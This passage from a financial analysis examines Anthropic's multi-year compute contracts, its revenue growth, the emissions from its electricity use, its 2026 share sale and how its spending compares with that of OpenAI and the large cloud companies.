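That revenue looks very high for a site of this size. Anthropic's total revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. River Bend would add 23% to that, although its capacity is only about 8% of 3 gigawatts.

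The main reason is the assumption that Anthropic would use the whole site for inference. But Anthropic projected that it would spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026. If River Bend were split the same way, at most a third of it would serve customers, and the extra revenue would be about $430 million a month. That is still twice the cost of the chips, and the training might lead to a better model that earns money later.

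The estimate also assumes that customers would immediately buy more Claude usage at current prices. That was reasonable in 2026, when Anthropic was short of compute, but may not be when several gigawatts arrive together in 2027 and 2028. Some of the gain is only a matter of timing, because a five-year chip lease that starts a month early also ends a month early. Anthropic gains a month of computing during a shortage and gives up a month five years later, which is a good trade if computing becomes cheaper.

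Electricity hardly affects the calculation. At $50 per megawatt-hour, running River Bend at full power would cost about $12 million a month, or 1% of the estimated revenue. Parekh also cites the energy analyst Hans Royal, who calculates that an AI company like Anthropic could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour and still earn a return. This is hard to reconcile with the $1.3 billion estimate, which implies revenue of only about $5,400 per megawatt-hour. But even the lower figure is high enough to explain why AI companies will pay for expensive on-site generators instead of waiting for a cheaper grid connection.

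They could also get connected sooner by agreeing to switch off for a few hours a year when demand on the grid is highest. At River Bend, ten such hours would cost about $18 million in lost revenue, compared with an estimated $1.3 billion for a month's delay.

### Where the electricity comes from

Better Data Center Project published its study of Anthropic's power supply on 16 November 2026. For the sites it could identify, the study separated the electricity generated by on-site gas plants from the electricity drawn from the grid. It assigned the grid electricity to the power plants most likely to increase their output because of Anthropic's demand (marginal generators). By this method, gas would supply about 87% of Anthropic's electricity in 2028 and coal 11%.

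The study attributes none of the additional supply to existing wind and solar plants on the US grid, because they already run whenever the weather allows. Meeting new demand with wind and solar would require building more plants. The study found that Anthropic had made direct commitments to renewable power only in Norway and Canada, and none in the United States. Anthropic says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power to its supply.

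About a quarter of the contracted power, or 2.5 gigawatts, would come from gas plants at the data centres. Four-fifths of that capacity uses simple-cycle turbines or engines, which burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same output because they do not use their waste heat to generate more electricity.

The study's central estimate is that Anthropic's electricity use would emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, within a range of 17 to 38 million. The central figure is slightly more than all of California's power stations emitted in 2024, and the range is equal to 1.1% to 2.5% of US power-sector emissions.

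The biggest uncertainty is how much electricity Anthropic will use. At the study's average emissions rate, emissions of 32 million tonnes imply average demand of about 7.6 gigawatts, or nearly 80% of 9.6 gigawatts, the most the study could match to specific sites. The low estimate implies about 4 gigawatts. Emissions in 2028 will be lower if construction runs late, but the study leaves out at least 5 gigawatts of contracted capacity without a known site, and some of that could be running by then.

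At the average emissions rate of the US grid, the same electricity would produce about 23 million tonnes. The marginal method is better for judging what Anthropic's demand adds in the short term, because existing nuclear plants and wind farms would have produced their electricity anyway. It is less reliable over several years, since higher demand can also lead companies to build new renewable plants. Amazon and Google buy large amounts of renewable electricity, and crediting Anthropic with part of it would reduce the total further.

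Better Data Center Project also writes that Anthropic's emissions could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined in 2025. The three companies' figures total 32.9 million tonnes, so the claim holds only if Anthropic's emissions are higher than the study's central estimate. The comparison is also uneven, because companies normally calculate such figures from a region's average mix of power plants, while the study used marginal plants for Anthropic.

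### Who pays for the grid

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centres. Microsoft made a similar pledge in January, and OpenAI made one in February. The Decoder reports that electricity prices in regions with many data centres had risen 12% to 16% faster than the national average, and that lawmakers in New York and Washington were drafting bills to make AI companies pay.

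Anthropic can apply this promise most easily at sites built for it, where it knows what new lines and equipment the project needs. At a data centre owned by Amazon or SpaceX, the owner deals with the utility and other customers may share the building, so Anthropic would first have to work out its share of the cost. The promise covers bills but not emissions, so Anthropic could keep it by building more gas plants at its own sites, which would put less strain on the local grid but add carbon dioxide.

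## Whether revenue can cover the payments

At its level in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would come to about $68 billion a year. The contracts in its prospectus require $70.7 billion in the twelve months after that quarter, then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic therefore has to grow or pay part of the bill from savings, and its share sale in November left it with a great deal of cash. It needs to grow by about 8% a quarter, which is modest by its own standards, but its customers have committed to very little future spending.

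### Results for 2026

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.41 | $2.06 | $1.72 |

The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter totals. The half-year compute bill comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter bill comes from a Chinese news report, *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026).

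Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted profit, which excludes pay in shares, was $2.463 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That was slightly more in dollars than in the second quarter, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it fell from 19% of revenue to 15%.

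The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from an increase in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments as Anthropic's valuation rose. That part of the loss did not reduce the cash available to pay suppliers.

### What a dollar of compute brings in

Kahn reports that Anthropic says it makes more than $2 of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute. In 2026 that was true only in the second quarter. The figure was $1.82 for the first half of the year and $1.72 for the third quarter.

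These averages combine two different kinds of spending. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, by Kahn's account, or about 15% of revenue, so each dollar spent on it brought in almost $7. A year earlier, serving cost about $1.0 billion, nearly nine-tenths of the $1.2 billion in revenue.

Anthropic spent about 2.7 times as much on computing for training and other research as on serving. Its compute bill for the half-year was $8.945 billion, and subtracting the cost of serving leaves about $6.5 billion. That fits Anthropic's own projection for the year. Kahn puts research compute at $9.7 billion, which cannot be right because it is more than the entire compute bill. That figure is probably the whole cost of research and development, including salaries.

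Anthropic recovers the cost of running its models for customers almost immediately. It recovers the cost of training a new model later, if the model is good enough to attract and keep customers, and a better model from a rival can leave it less time to do so. In principle, Anthropic could report a large profit in any quarter by training less, but only if customers wanted to use the freed machines, because under take-or-pay contracts it must pay for them whether or not they are used.

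### The coverage test

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four is $67.8 billion, which is $2.9 billion less than the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 is spread over 17 quarters, an average of $26.6 billion a quarter. That average is 57% more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which also has to cover its other costs.

Anthropic also has to pay its staff and run the rest of the business. The adjusted profit shows roughly how much cash that takes:

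17.0 revenue − 9.9 compute − 2.5 adjusted profit = $4.6 billion

That is 27% of revenue, which leaves 73 cents of each dollar for compute. If the share stays the same, Anthropic needs $451.6 billion ÷ 0.73, or about $621 billion of revenue over the 17 quarters. With growth of *g* per quarter, its revenue over that time would be:

17.0 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + … + (1 + *g*)¹⁷]

This reaches $621 billion when *g* is about 8%. If compute were Anthropic's only cost, 4.8% would be enough.

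| Case | Growth per quarter | Growth per year | Revenue in 2028 | Revenue to end of 2030 | Left after other costs and $451.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 0% | $68 billion | $288 billion | −$242 billion |
| Slow | 5% | 22% | $98 billion | $460 billion | −$117 billion |
| Break-even | 8% | 36% | $122 billion | $621 billion | 0 |
| Fast | 15% | 75% | $196 billion | $1,269 billion | +$471 billion |

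The fast case is close to Anthropic's own projection, which Parekh reports as roughly $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue for 2028. So Anthropic could miss that projection by more than a third and still be on course to pay what it owes by the end of 2030. The $471 billion surplus in the fast case is not a forecast of profit, because a company growing that quickly would need much more compute than it had ordered by November 2026.

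Revenue will probably fall short in the first year even if growth is healthy. To cover the $70.7 billion and its other costs without using savings, Anthropic would have to increase revenue by 15% in every quarter up to September 2027, or by about 22% if it kept its SpaceX machines for the whole period. In the break-even case, it would have to draw more than $50 billion from savings by the middle of 2029, when revenue would catch up with the payments.

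Other costs fell to about a third of revenue in the second quarter, and a further fall would lower the growth Anthropic needs. Anthropic may also owe less, because some of the payments depend on conditions that suppliers may not meet. But the growth needed would be higher if the test included the $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under agreements without a fixed value, and any compute Anthropic rents at short notice.

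To break even, Anthropic needs about $1.38 of revenue for each dollar of compute it has promised to buy. In the third quarter, it earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. If the new machines bring in nearly as much per dollar as the existing ones, Anthropic can pay for them. They may bring in less, because Anthropic will have to find far more paying work for them and competition may force it to lower its prices.

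### How long the cash would last

Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available on 30 September, including short-term investments and an unused credit line. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before costs. The banks that managed the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised Anthropic's proceeds to $91.6 billion, according to its announcement of 20 November (2026).

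The separate sale of $26.0 billion of shares to seven suppliers closed at the same time. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees. (The total of $119.5 billion in some reports includes about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, as does the $81.3 billion reported on the first day of trading.)

Adding the $117.6 billion to what Anthropic had in September gives about $264 billion, nearly four times the first year's payments. In the flat case, where revenue never grows again, Anthropic would fall $242 billion short by the end of 2030. Its savings would cover that gap and leave about $22 billion, but it would still have almost $450 billion to pay. If revenue immediately fell by half and stayed there, the money would last until around the end of 2029.

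These estimates leave out the payments Anthropic would have to make before 2031 for some of the later TPU capacity. In the flat case, even $25 billion of such payments would use up the money left over. The estimates also leave out interest on Anthropic's savings, which could add about $10 billion in the first year at a rate of 4%.

When Anthropic signed its contract with Lambda in August, one analyst thought the company could pay only by selling shares. Anthropic has since sold shares, and the proceeds would cover about 20 months of payments at the first year's rate.

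### The case for ordering early

Anthropic must order compute years ahead, when it can only guess how much the machines will earn, Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, according to EconoTimes. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects revenue to exceed the plan about nine times in ten.

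This is a very cautious rule for a business with such high margins. Retailers that must order stock before they know demand can use a standard formula to decide which percentile to plan for:

cost of being one unit short ÷ (cost of being one unit short + cost of one unit too many)

If Anthropic were a dollar short of the compute it needs to serve customers, it would lose about $6.80 of revenue at the first half's rate but save the dollar, for a net loss of $5.80. An idle dollar of compute costs $1. The formula gives 5.8 ÷ 6.8, so Anthropic should plan for the 85th percentile of demand. If it can always rent extra machines at twice the normal price, being short costs only an extra $1, and it should plan for the 50th percentile.

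Amodei's 10th percentile is far below both. The formula gives every lost dollar the same weight, but a company that orders far too much compute can go bankrupt, while one that orders too little usually survives. The formula also assumes that all the compute serves customers, but most of Anthropic's goes to training.

Planning for the 10th percentile means Anthropic should expect to run short of compute in most years, as it did in 2026. This suggests that its third-quarter bill for short-term compute resulted partly from earlier caution.

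It is less clear whether the contracts Anthropic signed afterwards follow the same rule. When Amodei spoke, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled at most about $105 billion, and by November 2026 they were more than eight times that. Revenue had also grown quickly, so a scenario that looked optimistic in 2025 could count as pessimistic a year later. Ignoring the company's savings, the commitments would still fit the rule if Anthropic thought it had at least a 90% chance of earning more than about $122 billion in 2028, but it has not published its estimates.

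### The case for caution

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. In the first nine months of 2026, $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, came from customers who pay for what they use. Subscriptions brought in another $6.9 billion. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

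Customers seem to react quickly to changes in model quality. Mowshowitz links the slower third quarter to Claude doing relatively badly against competitors during that period. He notes that users disliked several versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer, and thought growth would probably pick up in the fourth quarter.

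Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and growth may have slowed further by the end of the quarter. According to Parekh, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which implies about $5.4 billion for that month. August and September must then have averaged about $5.8 billion each. That would be growth of about 4% a month, or 13% a quarter. This is above the 8% a quarter Anthropic needs up to 2030, but below the 15% needed to cover the first year's payments from revenue. The estimate is rough because companies often calculate a run rate from less than a full month. If July's actual revenue was lower, growth in the next two months was faster.

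Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be partly responsible for the lower prices and discounts. If prices had been 15% lower and Anthropic had sold no more, it would have made no adjusted profit in the third quarter.

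Supporters of early ordering have a good reply to concerns about falling prices, which is that lower prices can increase usage and better chips reduce the cost of serving each customer. 22V Research expects token prices to fall, but it also expects newer chips to produce more tokens per watt and a larger share of compute to generate revenue as the demands of training level off. Serving customers accounted for about 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that share rose to 40%, Anthropic could do about 50% more work for customers on the same machines, and prices could fall by almost a third before revenue declined.

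They can also point out that customers who are free to leave have mostly stayed and bought more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had spent a year earlier. Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, including about 250 that had each spent more than $10 million.

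The sceptics' best reply is that falling costs help rivals too. A competitor that rents newer chips could cut its prices and keep its margin, and Anthropic would have to match those prices while paying rent agreed in 2026. High retention is not much protection, because it was measured in a year when companies were trying agents for the first time and compute was scarce. A customer whose bill grew ninefold also has a strong reason to look for something cheaper.

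Through 2030, the case for ordering early looks stronger. Anthropic needs much slower growth than it has reported for any quarter of 2026, and it has enough savings to survive several bad years. The main danger is a lasting loss of customers to a rival, which would reduce its revenue but not its commitments.

### How investors priced the risk

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Strong demand allowed it to raise the offering to 980 million shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That was well below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

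Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. They must have expected growth well above 8% a quarter, since at that rate Anthropic would spend everything it earned up to 2030 on compute and other costs. The price shows that they thought the possible gains outweighed the risk of the commitments, but not how large they thought that risk was.

Interest rates are a more direct measure, because a lender gains nothing if Anthropic grows faster than expected. In June, lenders wanted 8.5% on the part of the first TPU financing that Broadcom did not support. Lenders charge that kind of rate to a risky borrower, but they would want more from one they expected to fail.

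Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day, 17% above the offering price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, still gives a lower value than the $1.5 trillion at which the company had sold shares the day before. The two figures must use different share counts. The higher one probably includes shares that Anthropic had yet to issue, such as those Amazon will receive for its convertible notes.

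The shares later lost this gain, falling as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closing at $81.91, about 1% below the offering price, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while the investment firms Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive.

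Investors had already seen the compute contracts in the prospectus, so those few days should not be read as a judgment on them. Investors were also worried about AI companies in general. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an industry struggling to recover after a turbulent period. Some suppliers had fared much worse, with shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN falling by more than 30% in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it produced.

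As of early December, Anthropic's latest reported results were for the third quarter, and the company does not appear to have issued a forecast since the listing. Its fourth-quarter results, due in 2027, will be the first good evidence of whether growth is closer to 8% or 15%.

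## How the commitments compare with those of OpenAI and other AI companies

OpenAI is the closest comparison for Anthropic, because it also sells AI models and rents most of its computing from other companies. In September 2026 Parekh compared Anthropic's $517 billion with OpenAI's forecast that it would spend roughly $750 billion on compute through 2030. He concluded that Anthropic had the smaller compute total but the larger revenue. Two months later Anthropic's total had reached $900.9 billion, so it no longer seems to be the smaller of the two.

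Neither comparison is fair, because both set contracts that can run for twenty years against a forecast that ends in 2030. A fair comparison also needs the same kind of figure on both sides. A forecast includes computing a company has not ordered yet, while a contract total covers only what it has signed for and may include amounts it can cancel. Money already spent is the most certain figure but a poor guide to spending over the next few years. Some totals cover only rented computing, while others include buildings and power.

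### What OpenAI expects to spend

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had not decided when to list, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. Because the filing was confidential, outsiders have had to piece together OpenAI's plans from leaks, partners' announcements and analysts' estimates.

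| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Total cost of about 30 GW, over many years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute through 2030 |
| Early 2026 | $665 billion | Running and training AI through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Compute through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

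Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the $1.4 trillion figure. Four months later, The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026) reported the $600 billion target, citing a source who spoke to Reuters. Much of the drop probably comes from a change in what OpenAI was measuring. Spread over 30 gigawatts, $1.4 trillion is about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost of building an AI data centre and filling it with chips. OpenAI's partners pay most of that cost first and recover it through rent. The $600 billion was what OpenAI itself expected to pay by the end of 2030, so it excludes most of the rent on a data centre that opens in 2029.

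OpenAI scaled back some plans. In November 2025 it was aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025), but by April 2026 it was giving investors a figure of 30 gigawatts. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but by February 2026 it was close to agreeing on $30 billion.

The forecast then rose again, from $600 billion to $750 billion according to OODA Loop (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report and attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. Parekh instead starts from $665 billion, the figure in Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. OpenAI therefore raised its forecast by 25% or 13%, depending on which of these early 2026 figures is the better starting point.

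The highest figure, $856 billion, comes from a presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that this figure may cover more than the February target did. That would also explain why it is higher than the $750 billion also reported in July.

OpenAI's own construction could also be counted. In July it announced the first data centre for which it is the lead developer and designer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). The site is in Georgia, where OpenAI has contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of power between 2028 and 2032. A Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*, reports that the project may cost more than $30 billion. That is less than $10 billion per gigawatt, so the figure probably excludes most of the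 cost of the chips.

### OpenAI's main contracts

| Partner | Value | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 6 GW | Mostly still in development in September 2026 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | — | No published timetable |
| Amazon | $138 billion over eight years | Includes 2 GW of Trainium | Enlarged from $38 billion |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | — | A ceiling, with no guaranteed minimum |
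| AMD | — | 6 GW of GPUs | First gigawatt planned for late 2026 |
| Broadcom | — | 10 GW of custom chips | 1.3 GW planned for Broadcom's 2027 financial year |

The values come from *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a summary of research by the investment firm Bernstein. Most of the status details come from *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张). The total sizes of the AMD and Broadcom deals are from the companies' October 2025 announcements. The gigawatts in the table cannot be added up, because some of AMD's and Broadcom's chips may go into buildings that Oracle supplies, and that capacity would be counted twice.

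Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimates that OpenAI would spend $614 billion by the end of 2030 if every contract he could identify went to plan. He expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031. The two figures total $798 billion, which is more than the $710 billion in the table, so his estimate must include other agreements.

OpenAI's $750 billion forecast is $136 billion higher than Moerdler's figure for the same period. The difference is presumably computing that OpenAI has not yet ordered, or has ordered but not announced. Moerdler warns that the spending could shrink or come later if projects are cancelled or buildings finish late, since OpenAI starts paying for most sites only when they open.

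Oracle has the most left to build. It reported delivering 850 megawatts to all its customers combined in the three months to August (Oracle, 2026). At that pace, it would need about 21 months to supply 6 gigawatts, even if every megawatt went to OpenAI.

AMD is buying shares in Anthropic, but it helped OpenAI by giving it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI installs AMD chips.

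### Companies that own their data centres

Google and Meta also develop leading AI models, but they own most of the machines they use. Amazon and Microsoft own machines both for their own use and to rent to AI companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four companies' capital expenditure, which is their spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for 2026 |
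|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

These companies will spend about as much in one year as OpenAI expects to spend on compute in five. None of them has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion. His tally does not include SpaceX.

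Part of this spending is for Anthropic and OpenAI. When Amazon buys equipment for a data centre that Anthropic will use, the purchase counts as Amazon's capital expenditure, and Anthropic's payments for using the equipment count towards the $110.0 billion it has promised Amazon. Adding Amazon's capital expenditure to Anthropic's commitment would therefore count the same equipment twice.

Ownership also changes where the spending appears in the accounts. Suppose Google buys $6 billion of servers that it expects to last six years. It pays for them at the start, records a $6 billion asset and then charges $1 billion a year against profit. If Anthropic signed a six-year cloud contract for similar machines, it would record no asset or capital expenditure and would disclose the commitment in the notes to its accounts. Anthropic's commitments are therefore future payments, unlike Google's capital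 expenditure, which covers equipment it has already bought.

Companies that own data centers also commit to future spending. At the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started. The total of about $1.08 trillion is the best comparison for Anthropic's $900.9 billion because it covers nearly the same categories at nearly the same date.

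Alphabet can meet its commitments far more easily. Its third-quarter revenue was $127.6 billion (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*), so its commitments equal about two years of revenue at that rate, while Anthropic's equal about thirteen years of its own revenue. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's burden, because Anthropic is growing much faster and has until 2045 to pay. Some of Alphabet's commitments may also be for TPUs that Anthropic will use.

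Even so, the spending is straining the owners' finances. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell 70% from a year earlier, to $62 billion in the twelve months to September. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Amazon's twelve-month figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

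Meta has started using an arrangement closer to Anthropic's. It is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors will fund the rest. Meta will lease the data centres once they open in 2028 and 2029.

### What the suppliers' order books show

A cloud company can report its order book as a backlog, which it defines itself, or as remaining performance obligations, which accounting rules define. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) shows that the two were almost identical at CoreWeave on 30 September, at $132.3 billion and $132.5 billion.

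These order books can be used to check the AI companies' announcements, because a supplier should include only what a customer has committed to pay. The table compares the order books with the known contracts. The figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Order book | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $44.9 billion (7%) | $250 billion (37%) |
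| Oracle | $664 billion | — | $300 billion (45%) |
| Amazon | $578 billion | $110 billion (19%) | $138 billion (24%) |
| Google | $560.8 billion | $121.3 billion (22%) | — |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | $6.8 billion (5%) | $22.4 billion (17%) |
| Total | $2,612 billion | $283 billion (11%) | $710 billion (27%) |

On these figures, two customers account for about 38% of the five suppliers' order books. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the table uses the full value of each contract, although the suppliers have already delivered part of some. Anthropic also enlarged its contracts with Google and Microsoft around the time the companies drew up their September figures, and CoreWeave's $22.4 billion from OpenAI is a maximum.

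The figure for OpenAI's share of Microsoft's order book, however, may be too low. Early in 2026, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion total, or about $281 billion, according to *Microsoft’s Cloud Backlog Hits $625B With 45% Tied to OpenAI*. That is about $31 billion more than the commitment in the table.

Anthropic's share of Google's order book looks much smaller than it did in the spring. In May, Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic May Account for 40% of Alphabet's $462B Cloud Backlog* divided the leaked $200 billion by Google's order book at the time. The minimum in Anthropic's prospectus is lower than the leaked figure, and Google's order book has since grown, so the share is now about 22%. Anthropic's share of near-term revenue from the order book is smaller still. Google expects to earn just over 55% of the order book, or about $308 billion, within two years. Anthropic's minimum,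 at its average rate, would contribute $33 billion of that, or 11%.

Two AI companies account for more than 40% of the order books at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which makes it much harder to doubt that they could distort the industry's future revenue. Doubt is reasonable for current revenue, because most of the computing in these contracts has yet to be delivered. MZ (2026), a newsletter writer who spent nine years signing large cloud contracts at Microsoft, began a study of the filings in August doubting that two companies could distort such a large industry.

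Oracle has the most to lose if OpenAI cannot pay. It expects revenue of at least $90 billion in the financial year to May 2027. Even if all of that came from existing contracts, it would use up only about 14% of Oracle's order book, so OpenAI has to remain able to pay for many years. Meanwhile, Oracle has to finance the data centres. It had negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion in its last financial year and sold $20 billion of new shares over the summer.

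Oracle has reduced this risk in some of its newer contracts. It says most of the growth in its order book in the six months to May came from customers that paid in advance for GPUs or supplied their own. In October it told investors that its free cash flow would turn positive in the first half of 2028 and that it would raise at most another $20 billion before its 2030 financial year. Its shares rose by as much as 13%, which suggests that investors had been worried.

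Bernstein sees little short-term danger for the biggest cloud companies. It is more concerned about specialised suppliers that borrow at high interest rates and need continuous demand for their machines, because they could struggle once computing is no longer scarce.

### Is Anthropic's compute bill really the smaller one?

The best common period is 2026 to 2030. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, and $451.6 billion of its commitments falls between then and the end of 2030:

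18.8 + 451.6 = $470.4 billion

This probably leaves out most of what Anthropic would pay SpaceX if it kept those machines for the full term, which would add about $100 billion. Bernstein's $614 billion for OpenAI assumes that every contract goes to plan, so it is best compared with the Anthropic figure that includes SpaceX, about $570 billion. On that basis, OpenAI's contracts are about 8% larger, a difference well within the uncertainty of both estimates.

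Anthropic has not published a forecast comparable to OpenAI's $750 billion. It may pay an extra $175 billion under agreements without a fixed value. If all of that were due before 2031, its total would be as much as $745 billion, almost the same as OpenAI's forecast. Some of it will be due later, because suppliers will still be delivering chips in 2031. But Anthropic will certainly sign contracts that are not in this total, while OpenAI's forecast should already include future orders.

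| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known contracts, average per year, 2026 to 2030 | $94 billion to $114 billion | $123 billion |
| Expected spending, average per year, 2026 to 2030 | Up to $149 billion, before new orders | $150 billion to $171 billion |
| Capacity in 2025, by OpenAI's figures | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Future capacity | 16 to 17 GW, under contract in September 2026 | 30 GW, planned for 2030 |
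| Revenue in 2026 | $33.3 billion in nine months | About $36 billion forecast for the year |
| Annualised revenue in July 2026 | More than $65 billion | More than $40 billion |

OpenAI's compute bill is therefore probably still larger than Anthropic's, but by much less than the September comparison suggested. The gap in gigawatts may also be exaggerated, because it is the difference between Anthropic's signed contracts and OpenAI's plan. At the pace it kept until September, Anthropic could sign contracts for another 13 or 14 gigawatts well before 2030.

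The second half of Parekh's claim, that Anthropic has more revenue, is better supported. OpenAI was ahead in 2025, when its revenue was $13 billion, but Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was nearly as much as OpenAI expected for the whole year. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, $14 billion more than OpenAI's forecast.

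Parekh cautions that the two companies do not recognise revenue in the same way, which could matter for sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $25, Anthropic could report revenue of $100 and a cost of $25, or revenue of $75. The comparison would most overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's if Anthropic reports the full price and OpenAI reports only its own share.

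Even that would not put Anthropic's revenue below OpenAI's. If cloud marketplaces brought in the same share of revenue as in the first half, they would account for about $24 billion of Anthropic's $50 billion for the year. The cloud companies would have to keep 59% of that $24 billion to bring Anthropic down to OpenAI's level. If they kept a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would still be about $44 billion.

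The larger difference between the companies is how much they plan to spend on compute relative to their revenue. In its July presentation, OpenAI projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year. If revenue grew steadily at that rate, it would total about $760 billion from 2026 to 2030, roughly the same as OpenAI's $750 billion forecast for compute and less than its $856 billion forecast for compute and infrastructure together. Anthropic spent 56 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

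OpenAI would have to cover the difference, and all its other costs, with outside money. In its presentation, it projects negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. That is $27 billion better than it projected in May, even though its compute forecast was rising. Stan attributes the improvement to partners paying for much of the construction.

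## Whether fixed payments make it harder for an AI company to slow down

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. That autumn Anthropic was also signing contracts that it can comfortably pay for only if it keeps growing. The contracts make a pause more expensive, but Anthropic could still afford to release no new models for six months. Losing customers to rivals in that time would be a greater danger than the payments.

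### The argument

1. Anthropic owes most of its committed spending whether or not it uses the computing.
2. It needs growth to pay. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, in a passage Kahn quotes.
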